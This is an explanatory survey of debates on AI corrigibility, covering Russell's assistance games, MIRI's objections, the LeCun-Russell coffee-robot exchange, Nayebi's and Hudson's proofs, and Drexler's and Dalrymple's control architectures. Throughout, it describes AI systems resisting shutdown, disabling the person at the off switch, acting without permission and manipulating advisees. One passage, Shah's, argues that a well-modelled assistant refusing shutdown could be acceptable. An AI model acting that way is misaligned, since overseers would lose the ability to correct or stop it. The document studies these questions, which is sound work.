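Alexander's main example is an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour, so it has something to learn from people. They might tell it that shutting down would be the best way to get the colour right. But it can ask them the colour, then kill them and make the paperclips in that colour. Alexander thought the same reasoning would apply if the AI's values differed from people's by only 1%, or 0.1%.

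Russell began with whether anybody could build such a system. Alexander had written that nobody knew how to make a modern AI play an assistance game. Russell thought this was true only of systems based on deep learning, and noted that AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, still uses old-fashioned search through possible moves. Yudkowsky conceded that people can train a system that appears to pursue a simple goal in an artificial environment, but he didn't think they could direct it at objects in the outside world. He thought they could reward it for making a webcam image look a certain way, but didn't know how to tell it to make actual paperclips.

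They then argued about whether learning preferences is any easier than writing them down. Alexander had suggested that it only moves the problem up a level, because somebody still has to write the rule by which the machine learns. Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing down a method and proving it correct is progress even if nobody has calculated the answer yet. He added that Alexander's argument would imply that computer science had never made any progress.

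Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human preferences would almost certainly be much simpler than the preferences themselves. But he objected that nobody knew a correct rule, and that an incorrect one offers no protection. An AI with an incorrect rule would learn to do something people don't want, and having learned it by studying people would give the AI no reason to let them switch it off.

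Russell next argued that the machine should never become absolutely certain of something false. It would start with a weak prior, which rules out very little, and its beliefs would converge gradually. In the meantime it would act cautiously, ask permission and observe. Yudkowsky replied that the machine can stop deferring before it is certain, because it stops looking for evidence once it no longer expects to find any that would settle its remaining doubts. If it can foresee that point, it will defend itself beforehand so that it can still act when it gets there.

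Russell also tried to apply the off-switch theorem to the machine's plan to stay on and keep learning. This plan is itself an action that people might object to, for instance because the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. If the machine isn't sure that they will allow the plan, it should ask. If the plan is guaranteed to be harmless, Russell saw no problem with it.

Alexander printed no direct answer from Yudkowsky to this argument, but the numerical example can test it. The machine plans to learn the value of the action, at a loss of 1, and then decide whether to take it. The plan is worth 9 if the action is good and −1 if it is bad, or 5 on average. A person who never errs would allow the plan only in the good case, so asking her would be worth 5.4. But if she errs 20% of the time, asking is worth only 4.24, and the machine does better by going ahead without permission.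 Russell's reply therefore works only if the machine estimates that people are reliable enough.

Finally, Russell complained that MIRI had misunderstood the proposal. He argued that a machine could be sure that people want a universe full of paperclips only if its designers had given every other possibility a prior probability of zero. Even if the prior excluded people's true utility function, it might include another that was 0.1% off, meaning that a machine maximising it would give people at least 99.9% of what they could have had. Russell thought this would still probably be "way better than their own unaided efforts".

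Yudkowsky answered that any rule people currently know how to state would end up so far from human values that a machine maximising the result would destroy everything of value. He allowed that somebody might eventually find a rule that worked, which would produce what he called a sovereign, an AI good enough that people would never need to stop it. Even this AI would not let people shut it down, or let its programmers add any line of code they had left out.

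Russell measured the 0.1% error by what people would lose, so it was small by definition, but Yudkowsky was worried about errors in the rule itself, where a small error could have enormous effects. For example, a description of human values that left out only people's wish to make their own choices might look nearly perfect and still lead to a future they would hate. Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky offered a way to work out how much people would lose from an error of a given size in the rule.

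### Could a machine be wrong beyond correction?

Alexander did not side with either Russell or Yudkowsky. He thought their disagreement depended on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of what people want that could no longer be corrected. He wrote that everything Russell had argued made sense if this could not happen, and that everything Yudkowsky had argued made sense if it could.

A robot's wrong belief can sometimes be corrected. Suppose a robot is 95% sure that an action is worth +10 and sees a 5% chance that it is worth −20, which is its true value. The robot also believes, correctly, that the person at the switch errs 20% of the time. She presses the switch. By the rules of probability, the robot's confidence that the action is worth +10 falls to about 83%. Acting still seems to be worth nearly 5, so the robot would carry on if it could. If she reconsiders from scratch and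 presses again, its confidence falls to about 54%. Acting now seems worse than doing nothing, so the robot stops.

Now suppose the robot believes that she is no better than a coin toss at judging actions of this kind. Her decision then gives it no information, so it remains 95% sure however often she presses the switch. Its prior gave the truth a probability of 5%, but its model of how her behaviour relates to her preferences is wrong.

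Russell's requirement that the prior not rule out the truth is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The designers also need a good enough account of human error, and different preferences have to produce different behaviour. Designers could make the robot uncertain about how often the human errs, so that it could learn to trust her. But this is a step towards a machine that is uncertain about everything that matters, which Carey thought would need an impossible amount of computation.

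Alexander's diagnosis explains why the two sides kept misunderstanding each other about priors, but not the whole dispute, because Yudkowsky maintained that even a machine with the right model would refuse to be shut down. The two sides also disagreed about what an off switch is for. Russell's theorem justifies the switch by its benefit when the machine is unsure, whereas MIRI wanted it as protection against mistakes that neither the machine nor its designers had noticed.

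Shah accepted that an assistant with exactly the right model would sometimes refuse to shut down, and this seemed fine to him. If a toddler angrily wished that its parents were dead, parents who cared only about the toddler's interests would not kill themselves, because their deaths would obviously be bad for the toddler. An assistant that refused to shut down for similar reasons would be doing its job.

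Shah was also not bothered that the machine would end up pursuing a fixed objective. People distrust fixed objectives because they expect to get them wrong. A superintelligent assistant would have billions of years ahead of it, so it could spend a thousand of them learning one more bit of information about human preferences if that had even a small chance of greatly improving the result.

This defence covers only an assistant with the right model, and Shah admitted that nobody knows how to specify one. He thought that in assistance games, even a slightly wrong account of human behaviour might lead to catastrophe. But he wasn't sure, because people give a great deal of evidence that they don't want to be murdered, and a machine would have to misread nearly all of it.

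Shah and Yudkowsky largely agreed about what the machine would do. If designers can get the model right, or close enough, a refusal to shut down is harmless and may even be helpful. If they can't, they need an off switch that doesn't depend on the machine's uncertainty. Since nobody in this debate claimed to have the right model, MIRI had the better case on the narrow question of whether uncertainty makes an AI corrigible. Uncertainty still helps, because a machine that asks questions while it is in doubt is safer during that time than one that never asks.

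### Deference without uncertainty

Two recent papers try to prove that a machine will accept shutdown even when it has nothing left to learn. Each drops one of Russell's assumptions and adds its own requirements.

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, presented at a workshop in January 2026, dropped the assumption that deference must follow from uncertainty about what people want. His machine values deference for its own sake. It has five separate aims, weighted so that the safety aims always outrank its task:

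1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch in working order.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions with large or irreversible effects.
5. Do the task well.

Because the task ranks last among the machine's aims, no gain from it can make up for ignoring a person. The machine therefore waits for approval even if it knows exactly what the action is worth and thinks the person judges badly. The proof also covers cases in which the person and the machine see different things. Nayebi extended it to games with many rounds and to machines that create other machines, which must inherit the same aims.

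He also allowed for some error in the aims and in the machine's planning. In the one-round game, the probability that the machine acts without approval, lies or causes a side effect it should have avoided is at most proportional to the size of these errors. This improves on a theorem that assumes a perfect model. But the bound depends on the largest error in any situation, so it offers little protection against a mistake like Carey's sign error in the aim of deference.

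The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the machine will be useful. Nayebi proved that a corrigible machine can leave people worse off, and that a beneficial one need not be corrigible. To show that people benefit on average in the one-round game, he had to assume that they always switch the machine off when they should expect its action to be worse than a shutdown. His condition for games with many rounds is much harder to meet, because even in the worst case the machine's expected usefulness must be at least as great as the maximum the model allows in a single step. A machine that must always wait for approval will also ask about trivial actions. Nayebi did not present the design as ready for use with current language models.

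Russell's theorem also assumes that the machine is already trying to do what people want. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, regarded this as a difficult open problem in itself and tried to do without it. His method takes almost any goal, including a bad one, and turns it into a goal that gives the AI no reason to resist shutdown or changes to its goal. It works in three steps:

1. The designers let the AI reject a correction at no cost. An AI with the original goal would then never spend anything on disabling the switch, because refusing is free.
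2. The AI predicts how well each action would serve the original goal if it rejected all corrections. The designers use this prediction as its reward, even when it accepts them.
3. The designers add a small bonus for accepting corrections.

Under the new goal, the AI chooses the same actions as before, except that it now accepts corrections to collect the bonus. The method requires the AI to be myopic, meaning that it maximizes only its immediate reward, because it would otherwise have an incentive to protect its goal for the sake of future rewards. Hudson proved that myopia need not make the AI worse at its task, because the immediate reward already includes a prediction of the long-term results.

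Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds, simple simulations in which an agent moves between squares. In one, the agent could disable squares that might shut it down on the way to its destination, but was supposed to disable only those with illegitimate shutdown signals. Agents trained with Hudson's method usually did so, while agents trained in four other ways, including one with a hard-coded rule to accept legitimate corrections, almost never did. In the other, agents picked fruit and could receive a new policy if they picked unripe fruit under supervision. Hudson's method again came closest to the intended behaviour, but offering a large reward for accepting the change also worked well.

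The proof applies when avoiding correction has some downside for the AI. Hudson warned that designers must ensure that disrupting the correction signals has such a downside, because the method does not otherwise discourage it. Carey's last scenario would therefore still cause trouble, because an AI might dismantle the button to use the parts for its task, with no intention of avoiding shutdown. Hudson also pointed out that a corrigible AI may do permanent damage before anyone corrects it.

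## Doubts among machine-learning researchers and reviewers

Russell and MIRI agreed that a very capable machine with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous. When *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019, several well-known researchers rejected that premise and so saw little need for a remedy. Others, including some at Russell's own centre, shared his aim but could not see how to build his kind of assistant with deep learning.

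### Would an intelligent machine pursue a stupid goal?

David Leslie, an ethics fellow at the Alan Turing Institute, reviewed Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* for *Nature*. Russell did not convince him that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive. Leslie also struggled to find any intelligence in the machine from one of the book's thought experiments, which suffocates humanity while making the oceans less acidic.

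Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at Portland State University, explained the reasoning behind this reaction more fully in a *New York Times* article, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (Mitchell, 2019). She discussed another of Russell's examples, a climate-control system that restores the old level of carbon dioxide by reducing the human population to zero. Such a machine would be far better than any person at social skills and general wisdom yet lack common sense, a combination she thought was probably impossible. In people, intelligence is bound up with emotions, desires and a sense of self, and she doubted that anyone could separate them. She argued that nobody would "insert" an objective into a generally intelligent machine. Its objectives would develop with the rest of its intelligence, through living in human society, and its common sense and social judgement would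 temper how it pursued them.

Mitchell also doubted that a machine could gain the breadth of human thought while keeping the speed and precision of a computer. She borrowed a point from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. People's neurons constantly perform complex calculations, but nobody can use those calculations directly to add up a grocery bill. A thinking computer might likewise have no access to the fast arithmetic of its own circuits. Mitchell admitted that she could not prove that general intelligence needs human shortcomings. She expected general AI to take many decades, if not centuries.

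Hofstadter's point is weaker than it looks, because a thinking computer could use a calculator, just as a person who is bad at adding can. Mitchell's main argument depends on how people make the machine. A machine that grew up among people, as a child does, might well absorb some of their values. But it could also understand what people value without caring about it, as a confidence trickster understands his victims.

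The assumption that a system will do what people want once it understands what they want was also common in teaching. A machine-learning specialist in Finland complained that her university's most popular online course relied on it. According to the course, a superintelligent system would realise that people who asked for paperclips did not want the whole Earth turned into a paperclip factory. She was herself unconvinced by most warnings about AI, but saw no reason why a system would pick up human values "magically" while getting good at something else.

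Russell had expected this kind of resistance. His book answers a series of arguments for dismissing the risk, which he thought persisted partly out of tribalism, because AI researchers took the warnings as an attack on their field. *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* is his adaptation of one of the book's chapters for an engineering magazine. Harris writes in *Existential risk from AI* that Russell and Mitchell also met on the Munk Debates podcast.

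### The argument over the coffee robot

The most detailed debate took place on Facebook. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, a deep-learning pioneer then working at Facebook, argued that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. When LeCun posted the article, Russell and several other researchers replied. A reader collected their comments as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. "Instrumental convergence" is the usual name for Omohundro's idea that aims such as staying switched on help with almost any goal.

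Russell turned his coffee robot into a small mathematical model. The robot gets a reward only for fetching the coffee. A person might switch it off on the way, but the robot has a button that disables her first. The best plan includes pressing the button if there is any chance that she will interfere. If the chance is 1% and the coffee is worth 1, leaving her alone is worth 0.99 and disabling her is worth 1. The robot doesn't need hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct to arrive at this plan.

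Zador doubted that attacking people would be the best plan outside the model, because they might retaliate or build armed robots to protect themselves. In the example, a 5% risk that retaliation would stop the robot cuts the value of disabling the person to 0.95, so the robot does better by leaving her alone. Zador added that a robot too powerful to fear retaliation would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. This did not reassure Russell, who wants to avoid machines that nobody can ever switch off.

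LeCun thought that anyone able to build a superintelligent machine would not be stupid enough to give it such an objective without safeguards, which he compared to building cars without brakes. If the designers take away 10 points for harming somebody, disabling the person is worth −9, and the robot won't do it. But Zador's force field harms nobody, so it is still worth 1, which is more than the expected 0.99 for doing nothing. The designers can add a penalty for force fields, but then they have to think of the next trick. Richard Mallah, another participant, thought there were too many such caveats to add one by one, and that commercial pressure would lead people to sell AI before they had made it safe enough.

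LeCun also argued that a robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. He said people could attack it physically, just as a virus can kill somebody far more intelligent than itself, or build a second machine whose only job was to neutralise the first. He expected the specialist to win every time if both machines had similar computing power. In his book, Russell had answered a similar suggestion by predicting that people would end up "huddling in bunkers" while the machines fought. A reviewer on LessWrong found this unfair, because there would be little fighting if the defending AI were far stronger than any newcomer.

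LeCun and Russell both used Facebook as evidence. LeCun wrote that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. He saw this as the way people deal with any new technology, by noticing bad side effects and correcting them. Russell answered that it proved his point, since competent engineers had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. The example supports both claims, because engineers do deploy bad objectives and can correct them as long as the system can't resist. It doesn't settle what would happen with a system that could resist.

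LeCun and Russell also disagreed about companies. LeCun argued that societies had been aligning "super-human entities" such as corporations through laws for millennia, and that machines would be easier to align because people can modify them directly. He admitted that the laws occasionally fail. He also claimed that an existential threat to humanity has to be designed as one. Russell asked whether anybody had designed climate change. People created corporations to maximise profit, and in his account the fossil-fuel companies then foresaw global warming, planned for it five decades ago and outwitted everyone else. This is a good counterexample to LeCun's claim about design, at least for readers who agree that climate change is an existential threat.

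Towards the end, LeCun said he thought he and Russell agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a machine's objective. He thought they also agreed that people should have an easy way to train it through interaction, much as they educate children. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a powerful machine with a bad objective that nobody could modify, which he considered very unlikely. But Russell's coffee robot example was meant to show that a capable machine with a fixed objective would itself try to stop people from changing that objective. If that happened, LeCun was relying on the machine's physical weakness and on other machines to stop it.

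Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning and later a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, took a position between LeCun's and Russell's. He agreed with LeCun that human-level machines were not coming soon and that the Terminator was the wrong picture. He was also hopeful that machines could learn values, but he didn't think anybody could be sure of solving the problem. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might accept a 99.9% chance of success but Russell would not. He liked Russell's idea of a machine that is uncertain about the harm it might do and acts conservatively. He was at least as worried that someone would release a dangerous AI out of greed or stupidity.

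Bengio also gave a technical reason for caution. LeCun had proposed that if machines became too clever for people to set their objectives, equally clever machines could do it. He compared them to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces outputs such as images and the other, the discriminator, judges whether they look real. Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased, and that if engineers stop updating the discriminator and keep training the other network against it, that network ends up producing the same thing over and over. A learned judge of human values could have the same weakness, and a machine trained hard to score well with it would exploit its mistakes.

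A later reviewer of the exchange on LessWrong thought that nobody had changed their mind and that "confusion hangs thick in the air". Russell had proved that the robot in one model would disable a person, and Zador had answered that most robots in most situations wouldn't. The reviewer thought they should have discussed how likely seeking power is to be the best plan in a realistic environment, given the range of objectives people might build in.

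### What the favourable reviewers liked

Most newspaper reviewers were kinder to Russell's book than Leslie and Mitchell were. Ian Sample of the *Guardian* found it convincing and called it "the most important book on AI this year". Richard Waters of the *Financial Times* praised its rigour, and John Gilbey, in *Times Higher Education*, was impressed by its bold attempt to work out where AI is heading. James McConnachie of *The Times* had more mixed feelings, finding the technical parts too difficult for a popular book and the philosophical parts too easy.

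Scott Alexander, who later published the exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky, wrote in *Book Review* (2020) that *Human Compatible* "somehow makes risk from superintelligence not sound weird". He could imagine his mother reading it and nodding along. He contrasted it with *Superintelligence*, an earlier book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had risked giving a warning that sounded crazy.

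The Finnish specialist, who had a master's degree in machine learning and about five years' experience, read both books in 2021 and had the same impression. Bostrom's book made her take the risk less seriously. She found the technical parts of Russell's book credible and was pleased that "the equations were actually math", but she thought his approach was very far from being practically relevant with any method she knew. A friend who researched algorithms decided that Russell was "clearly not a madman" but chose to stay out of the subject anyway.

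Russell's reputation and tone evidently got him a hearing that earlier authors had not had. But many specialists thought assistance games were unlikely to be the right remedy.

### Why training does not produce an assistant

Rohin Shah explained the difficulty by describing training a network on examples as, in effect, a search through a vast range of possible programs for one that scores well. The search itself is fairly simple, and the program it finds is the intelligent part. That program would have to reason like the robot in an assistance game to provide the safety Russell wanted.

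Nobody knows how to make sure of that, because nobody designs the program. Training only constrains how it behaves on the training examples, and many different programs would behave the same way on those.

Suppose engineers train a robot to stop whenever somebody says "stop". One program might stop because it treats the order as evidence that its plan was bad. Another might simply stop when it hears the word. A third might stop only when it detects that it is in training. All three get a perfect score in training. The off-switch theorem covers only the program that treats the order as evidence, and the engineers can't tell from the score whether they have that one. Training the robot on an assistance game wouldn't remove the difficulty, because a program can play the game well in training without reasoning as the theorem requires.

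LeCun had made nearly the same observation in 2019. He told Russell that engineers train AI systems in advance to optimise an objective, and that the systems then carry out their task "with no regards to the objective". He found this reassuring, because such a system could not spontaneously depart from what it had learned. Shah's argument makes the same point worrying, because if the finished program need not pursue the objective it was trained on, engineers can't give it Russell's objective just by training it on that objective.

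Shah also had a more practical reason for not working on assistance games himself. The games need explicit probabilities for everything the person might want, and even a hundred yes-or-no questions about her preferences have about 10^30 possible sets of answers. AI researchers lacked good techniques for handling such distributions, and Shah expected AGI to arrive before they found any.

The LessWrong reviewer who had criticised Russell's bunkers raised a related problem. AI researchers can give a machine an objective by showing it many examples of the correct result or by defining an easily measured reward. Neither method works for Russell's objective, because it depends on concepts such as "human" and "preference" that a machine can acquire only after learning a great deal. The designers could start the machine on an easier objective and switch later, but they would have to know when the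 machine was ready.

This reviewer also doubted that researchers had been wrong to ignore uncertainty about objectives, an omission Russell called a huge blind spot. The reviewer thought that accounting for this uncertainty in existing AI would add complexity without a clear benefit. The reviewer gave Russell's rules a 5% or 10% chance of being a good solution, but considered that enough to justify a fair amount of research. If Drexler's idea of giving each system only narrow, short-term goals could produce human-level AI, the reviewer expected people to adopt it sooner than Russell's.

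### "Math poetry"

Shah nevertheless thought assistance games were "a pretty great framework". He called them "math poetry about what we want", meaning that they describe a good assistant precisely but do not explain how to build one. He compared them to Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (roughly, what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly), which he called "English poetry" on the same subject. Turning such a description into a working system would require knowing where the system's abilities came from.

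Shah would have been much keener on assistance games if he had thought powerful AI was likely to come from explicit planning or search. In a planning program, engineers write the part that compares possible actions, so they can make it do so under many possible sets of preferences. Russell didn't expect deep learning alone to produce AGI, and he explained in his book what he thought was missing. Shah believed that anyone who shared this expectation had good reason to work on assistance games.

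In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the designer of the introductory course AGI Safety Fundamentals wrote that assistance games were nowhere near as promising as Russell claimed. Shah suggested that they disagreed with Russell only because the two of them expected AGI to come from neural networks and Russell did not. The designer rejected this explanation, because some criticisms of Russell's approach apply however people build AGI. The designer thought that CIRL contributed less than 5%, and probably less than 1%, of the conceptual work needed to align AI with human values. Another commenter thought that 99% of the problem lay in how the machine revises its beliefs about what people value, which the formalism does not specify.

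Shah replied that people who want to go to the Moon should be excited to discover the rocket equation, which relates a rocket's change of speed to the fuel it burns, even though nearly all the work of building a rocket remains. The course designer thought the rocket equation accounted for far more than 5% of the conceptual work of getting to the Moon. Shah wasn't sure how to separate conceptual work from the rest, and nobody offered a way to do it, so the percentages are best read as expressions of enthusiasm or the lack of it. He was more definite about one of the criticisms that don't depend on deep learning, which he thought had about a 50% chance of defeating a serious attempt to make assistance work. If there were no other objections, he would have considered the attempt an obvious choice at those odds.

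They also disagreed about Russell's tone. The course designer thought he sounded much too confident for someone who had done so little of the work. Shah pointed out that the book lists many unsolved problems. For example, people usually act on a small part of a larger plan without recalculating what would be best for them, so a single action reveals little about their preferences, and those preferences change over time. Shah added that Russell was writing for the general public, who do not expect a "probably" in every sentence.

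The assistance game also handles changing preferences poorly, because it gives the person one fixed reward function. Shah considered this a serious fault in any plan to implement the game literally. A LessWrong contributor questioned whether helping someone requires modeling their goals at all, since anyone can help a tree by watering it and cutting off its dead branches without first deciding what the tree wants. Shah replied that even this treats the tree as aiming at something, such as taking in water and producing seeds. He thought later versions of the mathematics could drop the assumption that people are perfectly consistent.

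### Opinion inside Russell's centre

Lawrence Chan was a doctoral student at CHAI, with Russell as one of his advisers. After Alexander published the debate of October 2022, Chan said it was a mistake to think of the centre as a team working on assistance games. He estimated that fewer than half of its members worked specifically on AGI safety. Of those, perhaps three-quarters did something related to learning values, and perhaps a quarter worked on CIRL. By these estimates, fewer than one in eight members worked on CIRL, the proposal for which the centre was best known.

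Chan was not working on it either, and placed himself much closer to Yudkowsky than to Russell. Like Shah, he doubted that anybody would find a good way to calculate explicit probabilities for complicated preferences before AGI arrived. The only existing method he could suggest, as a joke, was to ask a language model how uncertain it was. He also shared MIRI's worry that an assistant with a faulty prior or a faulty model of people would stop deferring to them when they most needed it to shut down. He wanted methods that still work when the designers get the AI "a fair bit wrong".

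Chan thought the off-switch game did explain why people want an off switch, which is that they expect the machine might not do what they want. He borrowed Shah's phrase about poetry to argue that nobody should try to implement the mathematics directly. He also thought Alexander's readers had seen a simplified version of Russell's views. Russell had thought a good deal about how to keep an AI correctable and, in Chan's opinion, had taken account of GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020.

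Chan said that his position was not unusual. Another graduate student had informally polled people at the centre, and two-thirds agreed more with Yudkowsky than with Russell. This result is second-hand, and Chan did not report how many people answered, who they were or how the student worded the question. The debate had also covered several questions, so somebody could have sided with Yudkowsky because of fully updated deference or deep learning and still have thought assistance games worth studying. Shah himself would be hard to place in such a poll. Still, the poll and Chan's estimates together show that the centre's members did not generally share its founder's confidence in the approach.

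### A much larger assistance game

Some of the doubts were about scale, which experiments could address. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), earlier work had used small two-dimensional grids, about ten or fewer possible values for the person's preferences, and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons or gemstones. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with about 10^400 possible goals, in which an assistant helps a person construct a building in the video game Minecraft without being told what it should look like. Simple choices can combine to produce a number this large. For example, a design with 400 positions and ten possible materials for each would have 10^400 versions.

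No program can go through that many goals one at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues extended AlphaZero, the game-playing program that Russell had cited in his argument with Alexander. A neural network predicts what the person will do next and what she is likely to want built. A search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's next move, and can take their uncertainty into account. The assistant did better than those trained by imitating people or by reinforcement learning without planning, and human players who worked with it finished their buildings in fewer actions.

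This answers the objection that assistance games work only on toy problems. It also weakens the worry about explicit probabilities, because a network can learn to make useful predictions about a huge set of goals without listing them. But the engineers still had to define the set, which contains only buildings. Nobody could write down in advance all the goals that people might have when they ask a general-purpose language model for advice about a divorce.

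The assistant also has the kind of design that Shah had said he would welcome. Deep learning supplies the predictions, but people wrote the search that chooses the actions, so they know that it plans under uncertainty about the goal. Shah's argument about learned programs applies as much as before to general-purpose language models, which companies build mainly by training a network to produce good outputs. Finishing a building faster also doesn't show how an assistant would react to a shutdown order if its model of the person were wrong, which was MIRI's main concern.

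## The case for open agencies and a formal world model

Shah doubted that engineers could use a network's training score to tell how it reasons. Drexler and Dalrymple both thought powerful networks might stay unreadable, so they looked for safety in the systems built around the networks. Drexler relied on a division of labour, and Dalrymple added a mathematical check.

### Why Drexler expected divided work

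Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, began with organisations, which already do things no individual can. A chemical company needs organic chemists, mechanical engineers, accountants and people who deal with customers. They can train at the same time, because a chemist needs to know very little accounting, and the company would gain little by merging their daily work. Coordinating them is a separate job that overlaps only slightly with theirs.

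Drexler thought the same reasons would apply to machines. He cited a translation system from 2017 in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks, chosen from thousands. The networks had the same design, but during training they came to specialise in different features of grammar and meaning. This let the developers increase the model's capacity a thousandfold.

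Drexler denied that training one system to do everything would be simpler. He wrote, "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." His example was an AI service for engineering design, which has to discuss the project with a client, turn the conversation into technical specifications, generate candidate designs, and simulate and score them. The best designs are then screened and compared with rivals before anybody builds one. A single network that designs things well must do all of this internally, where nobody can inspect the steps.

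Drexler applied the same reasoning to an example from Nate Soares of MIRI, who had warned that a superintelligent system told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. Drexler found it hard to imagine developers treating cancer research as one task for one system to learn. He thought they would more naturally automate laboratory techniques, biological modelling and project management separately. Regulators, patients and reviewers already have a say in such research, and the law often requires human oversight, so he counted oversight as part of the task.

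Leaving the decision to people does little good if the system that proposes plans can manipulate them. Drexler's remedy was to judge advice by how well it would work if the client followed it. Suppose plan A is worth 10 and the client has a 50% chance of accepting it, while plan B is worth 6 but the adviser can raise her chance of accepting it to 95% by making it more appealing. An adviser judged by actual results will recommend B, because its expected value is 5.7 (0.95 × 6) and A's is 5 (0.5 × 10). If the adviser is instead scored as though the client will accept, A scores 10 and B scores 6, and the adviser gains nothing by making either more persuasive. Drexler warned that competition could still undermine this remedy, because the most popular advisers might be the most seductive ones.

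He didn't think competition would force people to give up the decisions altogether. Machines have to control a defensive missile because a person is too slow. But people revise long-term strategies over years, and a strategy can include instructions for a fast response, as American nuclear strategy does. A system that can make excellent decisions can also offer excellent options, and a leader could choose among them quickly.

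Most of Drexler's evidence is about efficiency. It gives a reason to expect developers to divide large tasks, but an efficient divided system can still do harm. His case for safety depends more on each part's incentives and on whether the parts actually check one another. He argued that the parts would collude to deceive people only under "peculiar and fragile preconditions".

### Capable parts with limited jobs

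Drexler defined the parts of his system by their functions. Engineers first decide what service they want and then look for something that can provide it. He used translation as an example of a narrow task that can call for almost unlimited knowledge. A translation system might do better if it knew history, geophysics and psychology, but it would still only turn one text into another.

By 2023, large language models could perform many different services, which Drexler hadn't anticipated in 2019. This didn't undermine his design, because "division of labor does not imply division of competence". Drexler thought a single agent might be efficient and cause no problems when driving a car or playing a board game. He wanted open agencies for work that combines many skills over a long period, and he compared the two approaches on four familiar problems.

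| Problem | A single powerful agent | An open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Changing its goals | It may defend the goals it has | People supply a goal as a prompt and can supply another |
| Understanding its plans | Plans may stay inside the agent | Planners must write plans out so that other systems can follow them |
| Preventing it from seeking power | Open-ended goals may give it a reason to seek power | Each task has a time limit and a budget |
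| Giving it the right goals | People may have only one chance | People keep developing and directing many systems |

The idea in the first row could avoid the argument between Russell and MIRI. If a planner produces a plan on request and has no lasting goal of its own, it has nothing to protect from correction. This works only if training produces such planners. Drexler pointed to language models, which by default generate text without pursuing a goal, but he admitted that they can imitate characters with goals, including characters that threaten people.

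The second row is also weaker than it looks, because a plan that other machines can follow may still be too long or technical for a person to understand. Drexler suggested rejecting poorly explained plans. He claimed only that an open agency would make imperfect safety methods more effective and their failures less catastrophic. People would still have to guard against dangerous agents built by others.

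### Dalrymple's plan, step by step

Dalrymple took the name "open agency" and many of his general ideas from Drexler, according to Kolly and Segerie's *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023). Their account is good evidence of influence because they wrote it after discussions with Dalrymple, and he proofread it.

Dalrymple (2022), in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, asked how an AI could help people "ethically end the acute risk period", the time during which a badly built AI could cause a global catastrophe. He proposed to separate learning about the world and people's wishes from planning, and planning from acting. He thought this separation would not necessarily make an AI less capable. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, has a similar separation, and he thought it could probably still beat GPT-4 at Go.

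His plan starts with a world model that people can understand. AI systems would write it formally, based on scientific knowledge, and people would review it much as programmers review one another's code. The model would have several levels of detail, from quantum chemistry up to everyday objects. Kolly and Segerie give the example of a robot doing a chemistry experiment, where the model has to include the relevant chemistry to rule out an explosion. When the room contains no experiment, the model can usually leave out the molecules. Some of the AI systems would search for events that the model allows but people would find astonishing, since these might reveal a mistake.

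People then have to use the world model's formal language to list what they want. Other AI systems would help them and would look for futures that satisfy the whole list but that people would still strongly dislike. Each such future shows that the list is missing something. Most items would be prohibitions, and Dalrymple hoped to express many of them as boundaries that an AI must not cross, such as the one around a person's body. These boundaries could protect people from violence and pandemics, but they probably couldn't require the AI to prevent deaths from cancer, because cancer develops inside the body's boundary and the AI would have to cross that boundary to treat it.

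Next, an AI learns policies by trial and error inside the world model, and a model checker tries to prove how well each policy satisfies the specification. The checker can divide the possible situations into groups and calculate an upper limit on the harm in each. If a limit is too high, it divides that group further and recalculates. A very capable AI can suggest where to divide. As in Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, people don't need to trust this AI, because the checker calculates the limits itself and a bad suggestion only wastes time.

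Several policies may pass, and the parties may want different things. A bargaining program would calculate how much each party would gain from each policy and choose a compromise in which no party could do better without making another worse off. The parties would then read reports on the chosen policy and on what is likely to happen without it, and decide, perhaps by a weighted vote, whether to use it.

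Once deployed, the main policy would assign small tasks to narrower systems with short time limits. In an example from Kolly and Segerie, the main policy runs for a week and a narrow one for a minute. A narrow system's reward turns negative if it keeps going after its time is up. Dalrymple wanted this "shutdown timer" in place of MIRI's shutdown button. Because stopping on time is part of the task, the incentive to stop doesn't depend on the system trusting a person's judgement or expecting to learn from one.

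Dalrymple's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) refers readers to "You can still fetch the coffee today if you're dead tomorrow", a post replying to Russell's line about the coffee robot. A timer that stops the machine does not prevent harm before the time runs out. Dalrymple acknowledged that people could use the pause to change course only if the specification had kept most of them physically and mentally intact until then.

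### Judging a plan by the worst model

Scientists often have several theories of the same phenomenon and no agreed way to say how likely each is. Dalrymple therefore wanted to check policies against a credal set, a set of probability distributions used together when no single one can be justified.

Suppose three models of a plan's effects put the chance of serious harm at 0.1%, 0.2% and 2%, and the specification allows at most 1%. A checker that averages the models gets about 0.77% and accepts the plan, while one that uses the worst case gets 2% and rejects it.

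The average assumes that all three models are equally likely. If the first two stay equally likely but the third has a probability above about 46%, the average exceeds 1% and the plan fails. Experts who can't agree whether that probability is 30% or 60% therefore can't use the average to judge the plan. With a credal set, they only have to decide whether the third model is credible enough to include.

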